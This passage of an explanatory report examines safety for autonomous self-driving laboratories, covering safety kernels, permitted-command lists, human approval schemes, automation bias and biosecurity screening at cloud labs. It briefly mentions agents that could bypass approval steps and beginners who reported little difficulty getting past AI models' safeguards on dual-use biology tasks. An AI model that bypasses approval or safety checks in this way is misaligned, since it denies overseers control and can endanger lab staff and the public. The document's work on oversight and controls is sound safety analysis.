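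The model can also go out of date during a run. If residue on the vessel wall halved heat loss, the supposedly safe feed of 1.5 mL per minute would heat the mixture by 1.5°C a minute at the limit. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents that proposes the same kind of filter, includes among its open problems safety under changing behavior and how to adjust the limits while a task is running.

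A physical limit can remove some of this uncertainty. Suppose the reactor starts at 20°C and the feed bottle holds only 30 mL. Even if all of it reacts, it can warm the mixture by at most 60°C, so the reactor cannot pass 80°C unless something else heats it. That remains true if the reagent accumulates, the thermometer fails or the software crashes. The calculation still depends on the figure of 2°C per milliliter, which a chemist can measure beforehand on a small sample. But the laboratory has to work in small batches. *Safe-SDL* recommends limits of this kind for high-energy materials work, where a control system may not react in time.

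Barrier functions are therefore most convincing for quantities people can measure directly and model well, such as the position of a robot arm or the pressure in a tank, and least convincing for reactions nobody has run before, which autonomous laboratories are built to find.

### Testing a step before running it

A controller can reduce a feed rate by a third, but it cannot move two thirds of a vial. For separate steps such as moving a vial or opening a valve, *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. When a bank transfers money between accounts, its software completes both halves of the transfer or neither. The laboratory version is called CRUTD, for Create, Read, Undergo, Test and Do. A request to add 10 mL of reagent over two minutes would go through these steps:

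1. **Request.** The planner submits the change it wants, and the system records it along with the reasoning behind it.
2. **Lock.** The system reserves the pump and the reactor so that no other agent can use them, and it saves the current sensor readings.
3. **Simulate.** A digital twin, which is a simulation kept in step with the real laboratory, runs the change from start to finish. The whole path matters because a mixture can overheat halfway through and look fine at the end.
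4. **Test.** Software compares the simulated path with the operational design domain and the safe set. It also allows for uncertainty, such as a reaction that runs faster than expected.
5. **Execute.** Only now do commands go to the machines. Sensors follow the run, and the system stops it if the readings differ too much from the simulation.
6. **Confirm.** The system compares the result with the one intended, and if they match it releases the equipment.
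7. **Abort.** If the test, the execution or the confirmation fails, the system logs the failure and does not retry automatically. Someone has to acknowledge the failure and find its cause first.

The confirmation step would help with the robot that drops a vial and carries on, provided a sensor can detect whether the vial arrived. The lock prevents accidents caused by two agents sending conflicting commands to one machine.

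The comparison with a bank fails at the last step because a laboratory cannot unmix two chemicals the way a bank can restore both balances. *Safe-SDL* prescribes "appropriate rollback" without explaining what that means for a step that cannot be undone. Stopping can also make things worse if the reaction still needs stirring and cooling. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, an October follow-up that shares authors with *Safe-SDL*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by requiring builders to label irreversible operations. The software can then require higher-level approval for those operations or refuse to retry them.

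*Safe-SDL* divides the work among three layers. In the planning layer, language models propose experiments, usually from remote servers. The middle layer turns a proposal into detailed steps and contains the safety kernel, a small trusted program that runs the simulation, checks the steps against the limits and gives final permission. In the hardware layer, local controllers operate the instruments and reject commands that violate the controllers' own limits.

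Because the kernel is small, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it follows its specification in every situation they have modeled, which they cannot do for a large language model. But the proof does not show that the specification covers the right hazards. If the specification has no limit on unreacted reagent, for example, even a perfectly verified kernel will not enforce one.

The architecture diagram in *Safe-SDL* shows the barrier function in the middle layer, but the text places it in the hardware layer, on dedicated electronics. The design in the text is better, because a barrier function that runs on the same computer as the kernel stops working when that computer crashes.

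The paper also claims, too strongly, that a single failure must get through several independent layers to cause harm. The simulation, the test and the barrier function may all use the same reactor equation and the same thermometer. In the example with 10 mL of unreacted reagent, all three would miss the danger for the same reason. A 30 mL bottle or a rupture disk gives more independent protection, because it does not depend on the equation or the thermometer during the run.

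### A short list of permitted commands

A laboratory can also limit an agent without modeling the chemistry. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) describes software that lets agents call only device commands that engineers have reviewed. An engineer writes a small program, called a driver, for each instrument. Each of the driver's public commands does one thing, such as moving to a position, dispensing a volume or taking a measurement. The agent looks up the available commands and arranges them into an experiment.

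Before a command reaches a machine, PUDA checks that the command exists, that the agent has supplied all the inputs, and that each input has the right type and falls within the permitted range. The agent cannot rewrite a driver during an experiment. It may help improve one between experiments, but the new version becomes available only after a review and a restart. In *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and the policy around it, Tobias and Wahab (2025) similarly recommend that nothing should be able to alter plans or code after a person has approved them.

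The main advantage is that people can check the system. An engineer can read 20 commands in an afternoon, but nobody can read every program an agent might write. Since PUDA needs no equation for the reactor, it also suits laboratories that do many kinds of work.

Limits on individual commands can still allow an unsafe sequence. If a pump's driver allows at most 5 mL per command, an agent can add 50 mL by sending the command ten times. The driver could keep a running total, but the safe total depends on the temperature and what else is in the vessel. An engineer who keeps adding such conditions is gradually building the kind of model that *Safe-SDL* requires.

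Ren and colleagues acknowledge that PUDA does not certify that the chemistry is safe or guarantee that every possible command is safe. They leave both to the drivers' range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and people. They have used PUDA in several laboratories that handle inorganic samples, make materials and measure devices, but they do not report how many dangerous commands it stopped or missed.

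Their paper connects this design to "Self-driving laboratories need an autonomy safety harness", a 2026 *Nature Synthesis* article by Chen, Li and colleagues. As Ren and colleagues summarize it, such a harness would connect an AI system's intentions to experiments that machines can run, monitored actions, and evidence that people can trust. PUDA, described as a "hardware harness", is narrower in scope. It provides the commands and keeps a detailed record, but most of the monitoring for chemical danger has to come from elsewhere.

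*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), from November, gives its agent less freedom than PUDA. The agent interprets results and picks the next measurement within limits that researchers have approved, but it cannot access the instrument directly or change those limits. On a real instrument that separates mixtures and identifies their molecules by mass, it found the best of the oxidizing agents tested and detected that some samples had failed to transfer. A separate analysis of the data gave the same ranking. So an agent can do useful work without direct control of the equipment, although choosing which samples to measure is much less dangerous than choosing which chemicals to mix.

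Researchers at Duke University and the National Quantum Laboratory in Maryland took nearly the opposite approach. Their paper, *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, describes a system for trapped-ion experiments in which the agent writes its own control code and a safety gate protects the hardware. That can work when the main danger is damage to an expensive machine whose limits are well known. A chemistry laboratory would need a gate that also covers the chemicals in use.

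### What builders have tested so far

The most striking evidence in *Safe-SDL* is a case in which its methods reportedly prevented a thermal runaway. The plan was to add a catalyst all at once, but the digital twin predicted that the temperature would spike to 300°C, so the safety kernel rejected the command and the planner switched to slow addition. The paper calls this a "documented intervention" in its account of UniLabOS, an operating system for autonomous laboratories.

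The source it cites for that system, *UniLabOS* (2025), does not document the intervention. It describes four demonstrations: a liquid-handling robot, an organic synthesis that made 5.3 grams of product, a set of workstations for making and testing batteries, and a device that splits water with electricity. None includes a runaway reaction, a prediction of 300°C or a barrier function. UniLabOS can check for collisions, impossible robot movements, wrong volumes and equipment that is already in use. These checks are valuable, but they would not predict that a reaction is about to overheat.

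The acronym CRUTD refers to a sequence of simulation and safety tests in *Safe-SDL*, but in *UniLabOS* it stands for Create, Read, Update, Transfer and Delete, and is mainly a method of tracking materials. When a robot moves a vial, the *UniLabOS* software updates the vial's location only after the devices confirm the move, which prevents some mix-ups of chemicals.

The intervention may have happened in a laboratory whose results are unpublished. The case is better treated as an illustration until someone publishes the temperature readings and the date. *Safe-SDL* reports no deployment results of its own, and its version note leaves them to future versions.

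*UniLabOS* includes one example of an automatic limit. In the water-splitting device, impurities in the water can damage the catalyst at high current. When dissolved solids rose to 1,965 parts per million, the software switched the device from a constant current of 1.5 amperes to a constant voltage, and the current fell to about 0.69 amperes. The software switched back to constant current once the water recovered. This was a simple threshold that protected a catalyst, not a person, but it worked on physical equipment.

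The simulation step has had a better test. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe VERID, a system at Google that draws on *Safe-SDL*. Every block of commands must pass a simulation before the liquid-handling robot runs it. In one experiment, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead.

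The simulation was much worse at predicting how liquids behave. In a series of dilutions, each step should have carried forward half of the dye, but dense dye stayed at the bottom of the wells and about 70% went forward. The agent flagged poor mixing as a possible cause, and a human operator found the cause by watching video of the run. In another experiment, a film of dye inside the pipette tips added about 40% to the intended amount. These errors were harmless because Delley and colleagues used only food coloring and water, but a 40% excess of a reactive chemical could be enough to start a runaway reaction.

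The remaining evidence is more limited. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into automatic checks on a robot's actions, but its experiments were all in simulation.

Zhang and colleagues' account is more cautious than the February paper's. They describe Safe-SDL as a "proposed" gate, with no barrier function that adjusts commands. Before a command runs, the gate would check its format and the equipment it needs. During the run, including long waits, it would check that the temperature and the robot's contact force stay below their limits and that the robot keeps a minimum distance from protected glassware. It would divide each margin by a fixed scale, so that degrees, newtons and centimeters can be compared, and use the smallest. If that margin got too small, a reading was out of date or a device stopped responding, the gate would block further commands and move the equipment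 to a safe state.

Unlike the simple reactor example, this design treats missing data as a danger. But it would still not detect the 10 mL of unreacted reagent until the temperature began to rise.

Much of the system is still a plan. Zhang and colleagues have built the basic control software, device connections and a command log, but the hardware tests and safety statistics "remain pending". They plan to cause faults deliberately, such as slipping grippers, lost connections and overheating. They would then measure how many dangerous actions the gate stops, how many safe ones it blocks by mistake, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. Even if the gate does well, they expect chemical, pressure and biological hazards outside its formula to need separate controls and a person's approval.

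## The case for keeping people at the important decisions

A control system can slow a pump before a reactor overheats, but it cannot decide whether the reaction is worth the risk. Many scientists want people to keep making such decisions however good the software gets. They disagree about how many decisions to leave to people, and some doubt that science needs autonomous laboratories at all.

### How much to hand over

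In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should prioritize controlling risk over adding autonomy. They propose that users train and pass a test to get a license and that developers be certified, much like drivers and carmakers. A committee that understands AI safety would assess each project, so that nobody has to rely on the researchers' own account of the risks.

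Tang and colleagues also want better alignment, which means training an AI model to act as people intend. This is harder for an agent than for a chatbot because actions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent could learn good practice from step-by-step records of how experts work, but they note that such records are scarce, unlike finished papers.

The last part of the plan is feedback from the environment. An agent would practice in a simulated laboratory, start with low-risk tasks and get more freedom as it met safety targets. It might also need permission from a committee of experts before each use of a critical tool. Tang and colleagues accept that more thorough checks would slow the work.

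Their licensing proposal became milder between the preprint and the published version. The preprint, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024), proposed recording every session under the user's license number, and irresponsible users could have lost their licenses. The published version protects privacy and trade secrets by giving outside monitors only anonymized patterns of use, plus details of critical incidents. Laboratories are more likely to accept that, but a monitor who noticed a rise in risky requests could not tell who was making them, so the user's own institution would have to find out.

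Mohammad Hosseini, who teaches preventive medicine at Northwestern University, asks in Newsday whether science needs autonomous tools. He thinks claims of lower costs often leave out the price of building and supervising the tools and redoing work they get wrong. He doubts the tools would do much for climate change, because people already know enough to act. Opaque tools would also make it harder for scientists to explain how they reached a result, which could damage public trust. He has little faith in guardrails, since people have bypassed some in minutes.

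Hosseini would replace "humans in the loop" with "AI in the loop", so that scientists do the science and AI checks and strengthens it. His climate example works because the main obstacles there are political. His argument is less convincing for a new drug or battery material, where nobody knows the answer yet. But his position would not require anyone to return to dangerous bench work. A robot following a person's written procedure would have protected Sheri Sangji just as well as a robot directed by an AI model.

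*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* takes the milder position that a laboratory should consider which tasks to leave unautomated when deciding whether to use an agent. It compares this to schools that still teach handwriting, which is slower than typing but better for learning.

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, would hand much more over to machines. He told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that scientists should frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while machines do the experiments. He compares this to choosing a destination and letting the car drive. He cites a figure that autonomous vehicles crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment, but no comparable figure exists for laboratories.

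Cong recommends adding this sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a good rule, but it would be much stronger if the control software, rather than the prompt, blocked every unlisted action until somebody approved it.

### What a person can approve

The strictest arrangement is for a person to approve every step before a machine moves. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on the team's work with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It recommends a confirmation step for actions that change an instrument's state, may affect data on the host computers or cannot be undone. Each approval should apply to one target and one proposed change, and software should check it again just before the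 action so that an old approval never authorizes a new action. For instance, if a chemist agrees at 5 p.m. to heat a flask, that approval should not count at 9 p.m. if a robot has since changed the solvent.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the approval step. BAIT MCP, one of the control programs that Du and colleagues describe, executes commands immediately and relies on the software around the agent to ask the operator first. This gives operators one consistent place to approve or reject commands. However, if someone connects an agent through software that lacks this step, the hardware will move without review.

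A second option is to approve a whole plan before it runs. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software for running agents at places such as the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that supplies more than 40 experimental stations. Many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can read the full plan beforehand. Osprey writes the plan first and shows what each step needs and produces. The operator can then approve, edit or reject individual steps.

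In one test, a user asked Osprey to move sets of magnets through their range and back while measuring the beam's width at 30 points. The software found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, looked up the recent range of positions, wrote the measurement script and ran it. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would have needed a couple of hours to prepare such a task.

Operators can turn plan approval in Osprey on or off with a short typed command, but the Advanced Light Source requires approval for every step that controls the machine. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey's plans as including safety assessments and confidence ratings, but Hellert and colleagues mention only steps, dependencies and error handling. An operator reading such a plan may know what will happen but still have to work out whether it is dangerous.

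The third option is for people to approve the limits for a campaign and let the software choose experiments within them. Researchers did this in 2020 with a mobile robot that searched for better light-driven catalysts. They set the limits, interpreted the trends and changed direction when necessary, while the robot worked continuously.

Finally, a person can watch the work and stop it. The student who checks the A-Lab's cameras from bed does something like this. Du and colleagues want operators to be able to override an agent immediately, whatever else they have approved.

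These options create very different workloads. OpenAI and Ginkgo ran 580 plates in six months. If each plate took 20 robot steps, approving every step would require about 64 decisions a day, including weekends. Approving a plan for each plate would require about three a day, though each plan would list 78 mixtures. Approving limits for each of the six main rounds would require six decisions in total.

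### Scales of autonomy

*Safe-SDL* arranges the possibilities into six levels:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People control everything, and AI gives advice |
| 1 | Assisted | A person approves each step |
| 2 | Human-on-the-loop | AI runs the work while a person watches continuously |
| 3 | Bounded autonomy | AI works alone within a strict operational design domain, with a person on standby |
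| 4 | Supervised autonomy | AI works alone for long periods, and people check in from time to time |
| 5 | Full autonomy | AI works independently, which *Safe-SDL* considers out of reach at present |

A laboratory moves up a level by building a safety record. To go from Level 2 to Level 3, it needs a series of operations without incident, "typically hundreds", though that figure does not settle the statistical question of how many would justify more autonomy. It moves down automatically after a safety incident or a broken limit, and can start to climb again only after people have found the cause and verified the correction.

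The automatic demotion is a good idea because it spares staff an argument about whether an incident was serious enough to justify it. But it also gives them a reason not to record small incidents, so the control system should record incidents instead.

A paper in *SLAS Technology* offers a different scale for synthetic biology, which rates methods, analysis and forming hypotheses separately (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *The self-driving lab*). Each can be assisted, partly automated or fully automated. A laboratory might fully automate its data analysis but use AI only to assist in forming hypotheses. At every level, people must check the work at each transition in the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning.

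This describes real laboratories better than a single number does. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 had considerable freedom to design mixtures but could not change the robots' protocols. But the scale measures how much a laboratory has automated, so a laboratory that handles food coloring can get the same rating as one that handles explosives. *Safe-SDL* at least ties autonomy to a safety record and a defined set of conditions. A laboratory could combine the two by giving each kind of task its own level and its own rules for raising or lowering it.

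### How often people miss the mistake

All these arrangements depend on people recognizing a dangerous plan when they see one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, makes that less likely.

The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

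| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, who read no mammograms unaided in the experiment for comparison. Even so, the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

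*Black Box Warning* summarizes a study of real practice in which doctors did better. They accepted a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat. A reviewer who stops three mistakes out of four is well worth having but cuts the risk only fourfold, whereas an automatic check that missed one dangerous proposal in 100 would cut it a hundredfold.

Reviewers may also become worse at catching errors as the machine becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) reports that both experts and novices monitor highly reliable systems less carefully. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift.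 A tired student who watches a reliable laboratory overnight while doing other work is therefore especially likely to miss a rare mistake.

However, a 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others, all of which gave experts tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used paid online workers with little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. A chemist who will work beside the reactor may therefore review a plan much more carefully than these experiments suggest. But the radiologists were also experts, and many of them still followed bad advice.

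The closest evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A laboratory therefore cannot judge its reviewers by how much checking they do or how confident they are.

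No one seems to have published a comparable experiment with people supervising an autonomous laboratory, but the overfilled plate at Ginkgo is a real case. None of the technicians stopped the run. If they noticed the problem in time, they may have been right to let the run continue, since the contents were harmless, but letting harmless errors pass is also how people learn to approve by habit.

These findings make Level 2 in *Safe-SDL* look less safe than its position below Level 3 suggests. Much of the protection at Level 2 comes from a person who watches continuously, and that person is likely to stop paying attention after hundreds of operations without a problem. A Level 3 laboratory with well-tested automatic limits could easily be safer.

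Some processes, such as flash Joule heating, are too fast for any supervisor to stop in time, because even an alert person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button. A stop button cannot prevent the overheating that starts a fire, though it may still save the building.

### The loss of practice

In a 2026 *Digital Discovery* article, Leonel da Silva and colleagues connect these problems to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the rare, serious failures. Handling those failures takes the most skill, and people lose that skill when they no longer do the routine work. Mica Endsley added in 2023 that the more capable and adaptive an AI system is, the harder it is for people to understand what it does and where it fails.

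In laboratories, Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry most about young scientists. A chemist with 20 years at the bench can use that experience to supervise a robot, but a student who has only ever worked with robots may not recognize a suspicious automated result.

This opinion article presents no new data and uses its main example inconsistently. It presents the A-Lab as a warning about too little oversight, then praises a project in which people carefully checked the results, but the reference for that project has the original title of the A-Lab paper. The argument about lost practice does not depend on this example, and laboratories could test it by comparing how well students trained to do experiments by hand and students trained on robots catch planted errors.

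### Fewer decisions, made properly

People who want to keep humans in charge have a good reply to all this. Nobody has to watch every pump. Equipment can handle anything that needs a fast response, and people can concentrate on a few decisions that reward careful thought:

- what a campaign is for, and whether the result would justify the hazard
- which materials, quantities and operating limits to allow, and whether to widen them later
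- any action that is irreversible or outside the approved protocol
- whether to restart after an alarm or an unexplained fault
- whether to give the software more autonomy
- what the results mean, before anyone publishes them or other experiments rely on them

People usually have hours or days to think about these decisions, and a mistake in any of them could affect many experiments. In an emergency, therefore, the equipment should be able to go into a safe state without human approval, but a person should have to approve the restart.

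The agent also has to ask for approval at a point where the experiment can safely wait. In one campaign in Toronto, more than eight hours passed between messages from the researchers. A half-finished reaction may not keep that long, so the agent should ask before it adds the reagent.

How a laboratory asks for approval also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If approving a plan takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, reviewers will probably approve too many plans. Reviewers also need the right information. A chemist can judge the danger better from "the mixture could reach 80°C if it all reacts at once" than from "add 30 mL at 1.5 mL per minute."

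*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. A laboratory could test its reviewers by locking the equipment, adding unannounced faulty plans to the review queue, and counting how many they approve. If they approve half, the laboratory should not rely much on their approval. The test would also protect the reviewers, who might otherwise be blamed for an accident they had no realistic chance of preventing.

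When people make fewer decisions, each one matters more. If a committee sets a temperature limit 20°C too high, every experiment in the campaign runs under the wrong limit. The people who set the limits therefore need to know the chemistry well, but automation may weaken their skills. Regular work by hand, on safe materials, would help them keep those skills, though it would use up some of the time that the robots save.

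## The case for screening experiments and users before anything runs

Interlocks, simulations and careful reviewers help an experiment go as planned. But if the plan is to make something harmful, excellent safety equipment will help the laboratory make it more reliably. Many biosecurity specialists therefore want laboratories to check, before running an experiment, who requested it, what it is for and what it would produce.

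These checks matter most at cloud laboratories, where strangers can send in work. If an AI agent designed the experiment, even the customer may not fully understand it.

### What AutoDNA did and what people did

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations* in *Nature*. Their laboratory, AutoDNA, runs molecular biology experiments that users request in ordinary language. The team built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general Google language model, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026).

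*刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina, describes how the agents divide the work. A planning agent reads the request and calls on other agents to search the literature, manage reagents, design the protocol, write the code and run the hardware. The system also reads the instruments' manuals and makes a short list of the services each machine offers, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipetting robot. These lists resemble PUDA's list of permitted commands, but PUDA's engineers write and review each command themselves.

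In the longest demonstration, the researchers asked AutoDNA to store a short message in DNA and read it back. The agents made and sequenced 78 strands and recovered the message exactly. That took 11,382 hardware operations over 203.5 hours, or about one a minute for eight and a half days. In other tests, AutoDNA found a cancer mutation in a patient's sample and improved a method of making DNA with enzymes until its yield roughly matched the best published by human experts.

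Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, handled a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations also used only nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), not living cells or animals. They therefore don't show that a beginner could use AutoDNA for dangerous biology.

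### Why a simulation cannot screen for misuse

AutoDNA tests code in a simulation before running it on its instruments. The simulation tracks the volume of each liquid and checks the instrument settings and the position of each container. In one case, it caught code that tried to measure a sample's glow before the sample was in the instrument.

The simulation would not flag a correct protocol for a harmful product, because the volumes would add up, the containers would be in the right places, and the code would pass. A person watching the individual operations wouldn't do much better, since "transfer" and "mix" look the same in a vaccine project and a weapons project. Someone has to look at the whole request to find misuse.

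In a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper, James Zou of Stanford University wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for laboratories to screen proposed experiments before carrying them out. He also praised the simulation, so he was asking for screening in addition to it.

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, had a broader complaint. Turner recounts that Lucks told *Nature*'s reporter, "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Screening a request would only partly address his complaint, because he also wants people to be able to keep track of the work after it starts.

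Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that such a laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan. It would include explicit steps at which a person authorizes the work, and staff would be able to monitor and pause experiments. Chen thus conceded most of what Zou and Lucks asked for, but the published experiments had not tested these safeguards.

### Whether AI and automation reduce the skill needed

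If dangerous biology still takes years of training, screening customers is less urgent, because few of them could do much harm. Supporters of screening often cite a finding that AI makes beginners four times as accurate on biology tasks. It comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which 57 people with little biology experience worked on hard problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use several AI models and others only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

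The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers relative to wrong ones. Beginners without AI were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 18 to 82, which fits the reported accuracy of over 17% with AI. Accuracy was therefore roughly three and a half times as high with AI, but the beginners still got most questions wrong.

On a test of practical virology problems, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. AI generally raised participants' scores, except on a long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper. On that task, participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which may mean that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information. Mistakes in the instructions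 and some refusals by the models make that result harder to interpret.

Zhang and Knight's team also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI didn't mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a count of refused requests, but it still suggests that a laboratory shouldn't rely on the customer's AI model to refuse a dangerous project.

All of these tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, the largest and longest of its kind. Beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. AI did help beginners grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more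 helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn from a video than from text.

Together, the two studies suggest that AI gave beginners knowledge much more readily than practical laboratory skill. An autonomous laboratory supplies that skill, so combining it with AI is more worrying than either study alone suggests. But nobody seems to have tested the combination by giving beginners an AI model and a harmless project at a cloud laboratory, then comparing them with trained biologists.

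Automation also moves some of the skill to the laboratory's staff. A customer who never learned to prepare a reagent depends on employees who did, and those employees can refuse. But they won't know when to refuse if they only see a list of bottles to refill. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer models are much more capable, so the results probably understate how much AI can help a beginner now.

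### Where the checks would go in an order

A cloud laboratory could first screen customers when they open an account, confirming who they are, which organization they belong to and whether they have a plausible reason to use the laboratory. If an AI agent places the orders, the account should still belong to a person or organization that is responsible for them. DNA suppliers have more experience with such checks than laboratories do, but even their methods are immature. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) finds customer screening underdeveloped in a proposal for enforceable standards. Because an intruder can steal a verified account, the laboratory should check identity again before sensitive work.

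The next step is to match the customer's access to the risk. A new customer might be able to run only cell-free reactions with harmless proteins, such as the reaction GPT-5 optimized at Ginkgo. To work with living cells, the customer might need approval from a university's biosafety committee, and the laboratory might not offer work with dangerous pathogens to anyone. The software could enforce this by hiding services from accounts that lack permission. The permissions have to cover organisms, materials and types of project rather than just commands, because almost every biology experiment uses the same commands, such as "transfer" and "mix".

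Customers would state the goal, materials and expected product when they submit a project, and a reviewer would look at its purpose before the laboratory quotes a price. People can lie about their goals, and a lot of legitimate disease research looks alarming in a written description, so the reviewer should compare the stated goal with the protocol. If a customer says they are testing a detergent but asks for steps unrelated to detergents, the reviewer has a good reason to call them.

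Approving an agent's first request can't cover everything that follows. When AutoDNA improved its method of making DNA, it tried different buffers, detergents, reaction times and concentrations, and nobody had defined the full range of options beforehand. The reviewer could instead approve limits for the whole campaign, in this case on its materials and product, and the software would send the plan back if the agent went outside them.

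DNA needs a separate check because a sequence can be dangerous even if the protocol around it looks ordinary. Screening software compares each ordered sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the laboratory buys its DNA, the supplier can run this check when the order arrives. AutoDNA makes its own DNA, so there may be no outside supplier to do it. In that case the sequence has to be screened before synthesis, and the synthesizer should not start without clearance.

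A laboratory can limit the materials it stocks and the samples it accepts from customers. A robot can use only what somebody has loaded, so a laboratory that neither stocks nor accepts dangerous organisms removes many of the worst possibilities. This approach comes closest to the top of the hierarchy of controls, and it doesn't require anyone to guess a customer's intentions. But it also rules out legitimate research on those organisms, including some work on vaccines.

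Finally, a named person would have to approve any project that a reviewer had flagged before it could run, and the laboratory would keep a record of the account, each version of the plan, the materials and the people who approved them. The record should also cover what the machines actually did. Investigators could then use it to find out whether the customer lied, the agent changed the plan or a reviewer made a mistake, although a record can't stop a harmful experiment. Staff also need the power Chen described to pause a run, and the laboratory has to decide in advance how to keep the material contained while they investigate.

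Turner wants laboratories to test such controls on the complete system, with agents that can act as well as write text. A screen that classifies written descriptions well may still fail if an agent can reach the instruments without going through it.

### What the rules required in late 2026

American rules concentrate on DNA and listed pathogens. The government's guidance on DNA screening was voluntary when it began in 2010 and later became a condition of federal funding, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a replacement, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

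The new policy, NSTM-6, is considerably stronger than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains what it requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

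- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A benchtop synthesizer must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and may be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

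The policy takes full effect in October 2027. In a China Science Daily report, 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for its role. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy covers only newly made synthesizers. She considers screening necessary but would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

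A cloud laboratory must buy its DNA from certified suppliers if it receives federal life sciences money, but not if all its customers and investors are private. NTI describes no requirement for any laboratory to review the purpose of its customers' experiments.

The Federal Select Agent Program controls by law who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, whatever the source of funding. Legis1 (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that no other single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that calls for monitoring dangers from AI. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the policy would make researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new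 high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Because it is an executive policy, it is probably enforced mostly through funding too.

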